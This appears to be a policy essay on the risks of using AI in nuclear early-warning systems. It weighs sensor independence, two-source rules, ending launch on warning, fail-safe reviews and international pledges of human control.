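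Showing the underlying data has better evidence behind it. Wickens uses "transparency" both for explanations of what a machine is doing and for clear displays of the data it is working from. The height display in his air traffic experiment was of the second kind. It made the aid's first mistake much less harmful and slightly improved performance when the aid was right. Wickens contrasts this with giving the machine less to do, which reduces the harm from its failures but also the benefit when it works.

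A warning centre could show infrared images and radar tracks beside the AI's conclusion. But the display in the experiment happened to show the one thing that was wrong with the advice, and nobody knows in advance which data would reveal a warning system's next fault. Raw satellite data would not have helped Petrov much, because the sunlight that caused the false alarm was in that data, so he needed a different sensor.

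### A second sensor that AI does not touch

Officers who trust their satellites completely can still notice that the radars show nothing, as long as they look at them, so independent confirmation does not depend on a suspicious crew. The same check exposed most of the American false alarms.

An AI that combines data from all the sensors could end the independence of satellite and radar warnings, even if every sensor kept working. It could make the same mistake about both kinds of data, and it might also use one sensor's data to decide how to interpret the other's.

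In the earlier example, a satellite and a radar each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and both did so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that whenever the satellite reports a launch, the AI searches the radar data harder along the missile's expected path and accepts fainter echoes. Engineers would want this because it finds more real missiles. But if the search also finds a false echo one time in ten, the two sensors will appear to confirm a false attack once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Anyone who saw the sensors agree and multiplied their separate error rates would underestimate the chance of a false confirmation a hundredfold.

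Leveson explains why a standard safety analysis could miss this. Engineers usually estimate the reliability of each component and then combine the estimates, which works only if the components operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback. A radar search that depends on the satellite's report breaks these conditions, even though neither the satellite nor the radar has failed.

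Several AI programs would not necessarily be better than one. Programs trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes, and if one program's output is another's input, the second can repeat the first's error and appear to confirm it. Asking a program to check its own work has a similar limit. Keating reports that after an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, probably because of outdated data, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That might catch an old record, but it would not catch an error that the system makes every time it reads the same data.

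Engineers can preserve independence by letting the AI read the satellite and radar data and also giving the crew data that has not passed through the AI. Raw data from at least one sensor would go to the command posts on a separate line, through simple software, much as some sensor data did in 1979 and 1980.

Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on a Russian news site that draws on the South China Morning Post, describes a proposal with a similar purpose. Experts suggest isolating launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Data would reach command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let information flow in one direction, and human operators would have to handle it. A diode would stop the AI from sending commands to a launcher, but a false report could still pass through in the permitted direction.

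Better satellites could also weaken the radar check unless the radars improve as well. SciTec says the new American processing software detects stealthier threats. If satellites often detect real launches that the radars miss, crews will get used to radars showing nothing, and the lack of radar confirmation will no longer give them much reason to doubt a satellite warning.

### A written rule that no single source suffices

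A military command could forbid its crews to report high confidence based on a single source, however reliable. The rule would bind officers whether or not they trusted the source. After the first false alarm of June 1980, Strategic Air Command adopted a similar rule for alerting its bombers.

Such a rule depends on what counts as a source. According to Blair, NORAD counted strategic intelligence as equal to a satellite or a radar, so one faulty sensor during a tense month could meet the standard. AI fusion raises the same question, because a single assessment might draw on five sensors. To work, the rule would have to count the separate routes by which an error could arrive, so five sensors whose data reach the crew through one program would count as one source.

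A rule can also remain in force but lose its effect. In Leveson's fictional missile-defence system, the computer may enable a launcher only when an operator has authorised firing and at least one track is "active". Operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a period without radar data or the passing of the predicted impact time. If they deselect all the options, old tracks stay active indefinitely, and one mistaken authorisation could enable the launcher when there is nothing to shoot at, even though the system is following the rule. A two-source rule could lose its effect in the same way if the software accepted a stale radar track as confirmation.

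There is little public evidence on whether warning centres drop such rules after quiet years, but other organisations have relaxed precautions over time. Leveson lists the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* among accidents whose organisational causes were at least as important as the technical ones. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and because those shuttles returned, managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. On *Columbia*'s last flight, a foam strike broke open a wing.

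She also thinks software engineers have abandoned habits that once worked. NASA's shuttle programmers wrote detailed requirements before they wrote any code, while many later projects, including some in defence, start with the code. This is her judgement of the profession rather than a measured trend, but it fits the worry that people discard precautions when they no longer see the benefit.

Crews could apply a two-source rule for missile warning to every missile they track, so they would practise it on every shift, which is an advantage over precautions used only in emergencies. But daily use would also show that each check takes time and almost never changes the answer. After ten thousand correct satellite reports in a row, a commander who wanted faster warning would have a good argument for dropping the radar check. So greater reliability could make false alarms more dangerous even if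 the crews remained as sceptical as ever.

### More time instead of more doubt

All these remedies require somebody to notice an error within minutes. Others think the shortage of time matters more than the degree of trust. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin studies security policy at Stanford.

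Slovic and Lin (2020) had earlier argued that people mostly think through fast, intuitive reactions, which serve them well except when the stakes are high, and that relying on such reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. On this view, a president with seven minutes to decide would struggle to choose well even with an excellent warning system. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Slovic and Lin have proposed removing launch on warning from war plans, requiring at least one person besides the president to agree to any nuclear use, and having leaders follow formal methods of decision analysis.

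Ending launch on warning would reduce the risk of a needless launch more than any improvement in trust or accuracy. A false alarm can cause a needless launch only if someone fires before the warheads were due to land. On Blair's timeline, a president who launches on warning has radar data for two to seven minutes before the deadline. A president who waits until the thirtieth minute has it for fifteen to twenty minutes, and by then it is clear whether the alarm was real. Ending launch on warning would also work without anyone knowing the system's false alarm rate, which no realistic record could confirm.

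A second person's agreement would add less protection than it seems to if both people relied on the same information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would accept a convincing false alarm one time in 20. If they judged it independently, both would accept it one time in 400. If they sat in the same conference and heard the same confidence figure, they would nearly always agree, so both would accept it close to one time in 20. The second person needs different information, or enough time to get it.

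Removing an option from a plan also leaves the missiles ready to fire, and an American president could still order a launch. De-alerting, which means changing the status of weapons so that crews can no longer fire them within minutes, would be harder to reverse in a crisis. India has promoted a United Nations resolution against hair-trigger alerts since 1998 and restated its general position in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it would give up less by de-alerting than a country whose plans include launch on warning.

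Even a country that always waited could suffer from a trusted false alarm. Its commanders might send up bombers or disperse missiles as a precaution, and an opponent who saw this might think the country was preparing to attack.

### Reviews and simpler machines

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what human control means if AI has shortened decision times so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. It calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

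Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine both assumptions. It adds that AI developers rarely know how nuclear forces work, and that many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about advanced AI.

Reviewers could look for problems that a duty crew would never see, such as a radar line that now runs through the fusion program, test data that could reach a live screen, or a two-source rule that nobody applies any more. They could not show that a system gives a false alarm only once in thousands of years. Their findings would help only if the government were willing to act on them, probably in secret.

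Leveson would go further and keep AI out of nuclear command systems, because she sees no way for engineers to justify trust in it now or in the foreseeable future. She attributes past safety to simple designs and conservative methods. She wants designers to remove unnecessary complexity and to prefer hardware wherever they can be more confident in it than in software. She admits that avoiding software in critical functions "will not be possible going forward", so she also recommends analysing how a system's parts interact. The Missile Defense Agency did this with her method in 2005 to look for ways its interceptors might launch by accident.

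The history of false alarms only partly supports her. Conservative engineering did not prevent the alarms of 1960 and 1980. The first came from a radar that met its specifications and the second from a 46-cent chip. Officers' cross-checks did much to stop them. Her ban would also give up any reduction in false alarms that AI can deliver. McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) is "profoundly wrong" as a principle.

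The two positions can be combined. Engineers could use AI to find launches in the satellite data and hold the confirming radar line to Leveson's standard. The AI would make the satellite channel more accurate, and the radar channel, which engineers can test and understand, would protect against the satellite channel's unforeseen errors.

### What a slower response might cost

Opponents of slower postures reply that waiting could expose a country's silos, and the leaders who have to order retaliation, to attack. The main answer has long been submarines at sea, because an enemy cannot easily find them.

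AI could weaken that answer. The ChinaTalk discussion raises the possibility that future AI will make the oceans transparent and threaten the survival of submarines. In a 2018 World Economic Forum article, policy researcher Edward Geist warns that autonomous systems could make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone. A system that combined drone, satellite and other data might convince an adversary that a first strike could destroy its ability to retaliate, and the adversary would look for a way to restore that ability. Launch on warning is one such way. AI might therefore make leaders less willing to wait while also making their warning systems more believable. These capabilities are speculative, but a country that merely feared them could react in the same way.

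The objection is weaker against a short delay than against waiting for the warheads to arrive. If a missile came from Russia, a president could wait for radar data, which would be available by about the fifteenth minute on Blair's timeline, and still have about two minutes before the deadline. The silos would be no more exposed than they are now. Two minutes is very little, and a missile from a nearby submarine might not leave even that. But requiring radar data before a decision would at least prevent a launch based on satellite data alone.

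### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded to AI with promises about who makes decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success with China that the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

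The statement does not change the trust problem. A president who believes a false alarm and orders a launch has kept the promise, because a human made the decision. The American commitment of 2022 went further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president as well as to carrying out his decision. But an officer who approves every AI report within seconds still counts as a human in the loop. Keating makes this argument using the case of the Chinese ship, where people made the decisions but based them on a false belief that came from AI.

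The promise was probably easy to make because few officials wanted what it forbade. McGuire recalled that when he suggested it in 2021, people at the Defense Department thought it was odd and asked why anyone would let AI decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch, and that AI raises the danger of war by affecting people's decisions, for instance by making them misjudge an opponent.

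Newer commitments have widened the support for human control more than its content:

| Date | Commitment or talks | Position of the nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain and France adopt versions of the American pledge | Both have nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 calls for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems | None supported it |
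| October 2026 | India tells the UN that humans should decide on nuclear use | India's own statement |
| November 2026 | Talks on human control around a summit in Shenzhen | The United States, China and Russia took part |
| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons call for human control | All nine boycotted the conference |

Pravda.Ru reported both the Shenzhen talks and the vote on the resolution. It says the nuclear-armed states rejected the resolution because its vague language might restrict military development. The December 2026 declaration comes closest to addressing the trust problem. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, it warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and control, but the countries that agreed to it have no nuclear weapons.

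Chatham House suggests extending the American and Chinese pledge to all nuclear-armed states, through separate national statements if a joint one is too difficult. According to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of her essay, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, the scholar Erin Dumbacher argues that people should keep control of early-warning systems as well as launches, at least until engineers can stop AI from inventing facts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the pledge's broad principle into operational safeguards.

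An agreement to reduce overtrust could require each country to keep a confirming sensor whose data reach its commanders without passing through AI, and to treat any AI assessment as a single source. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. Verification matters less here than in most arms control, because a country that keeps its own independent sensor is less likely to launch by mistake even if its rivals cheat. Each country therefore has reason to keep one without waiting for an agreement.
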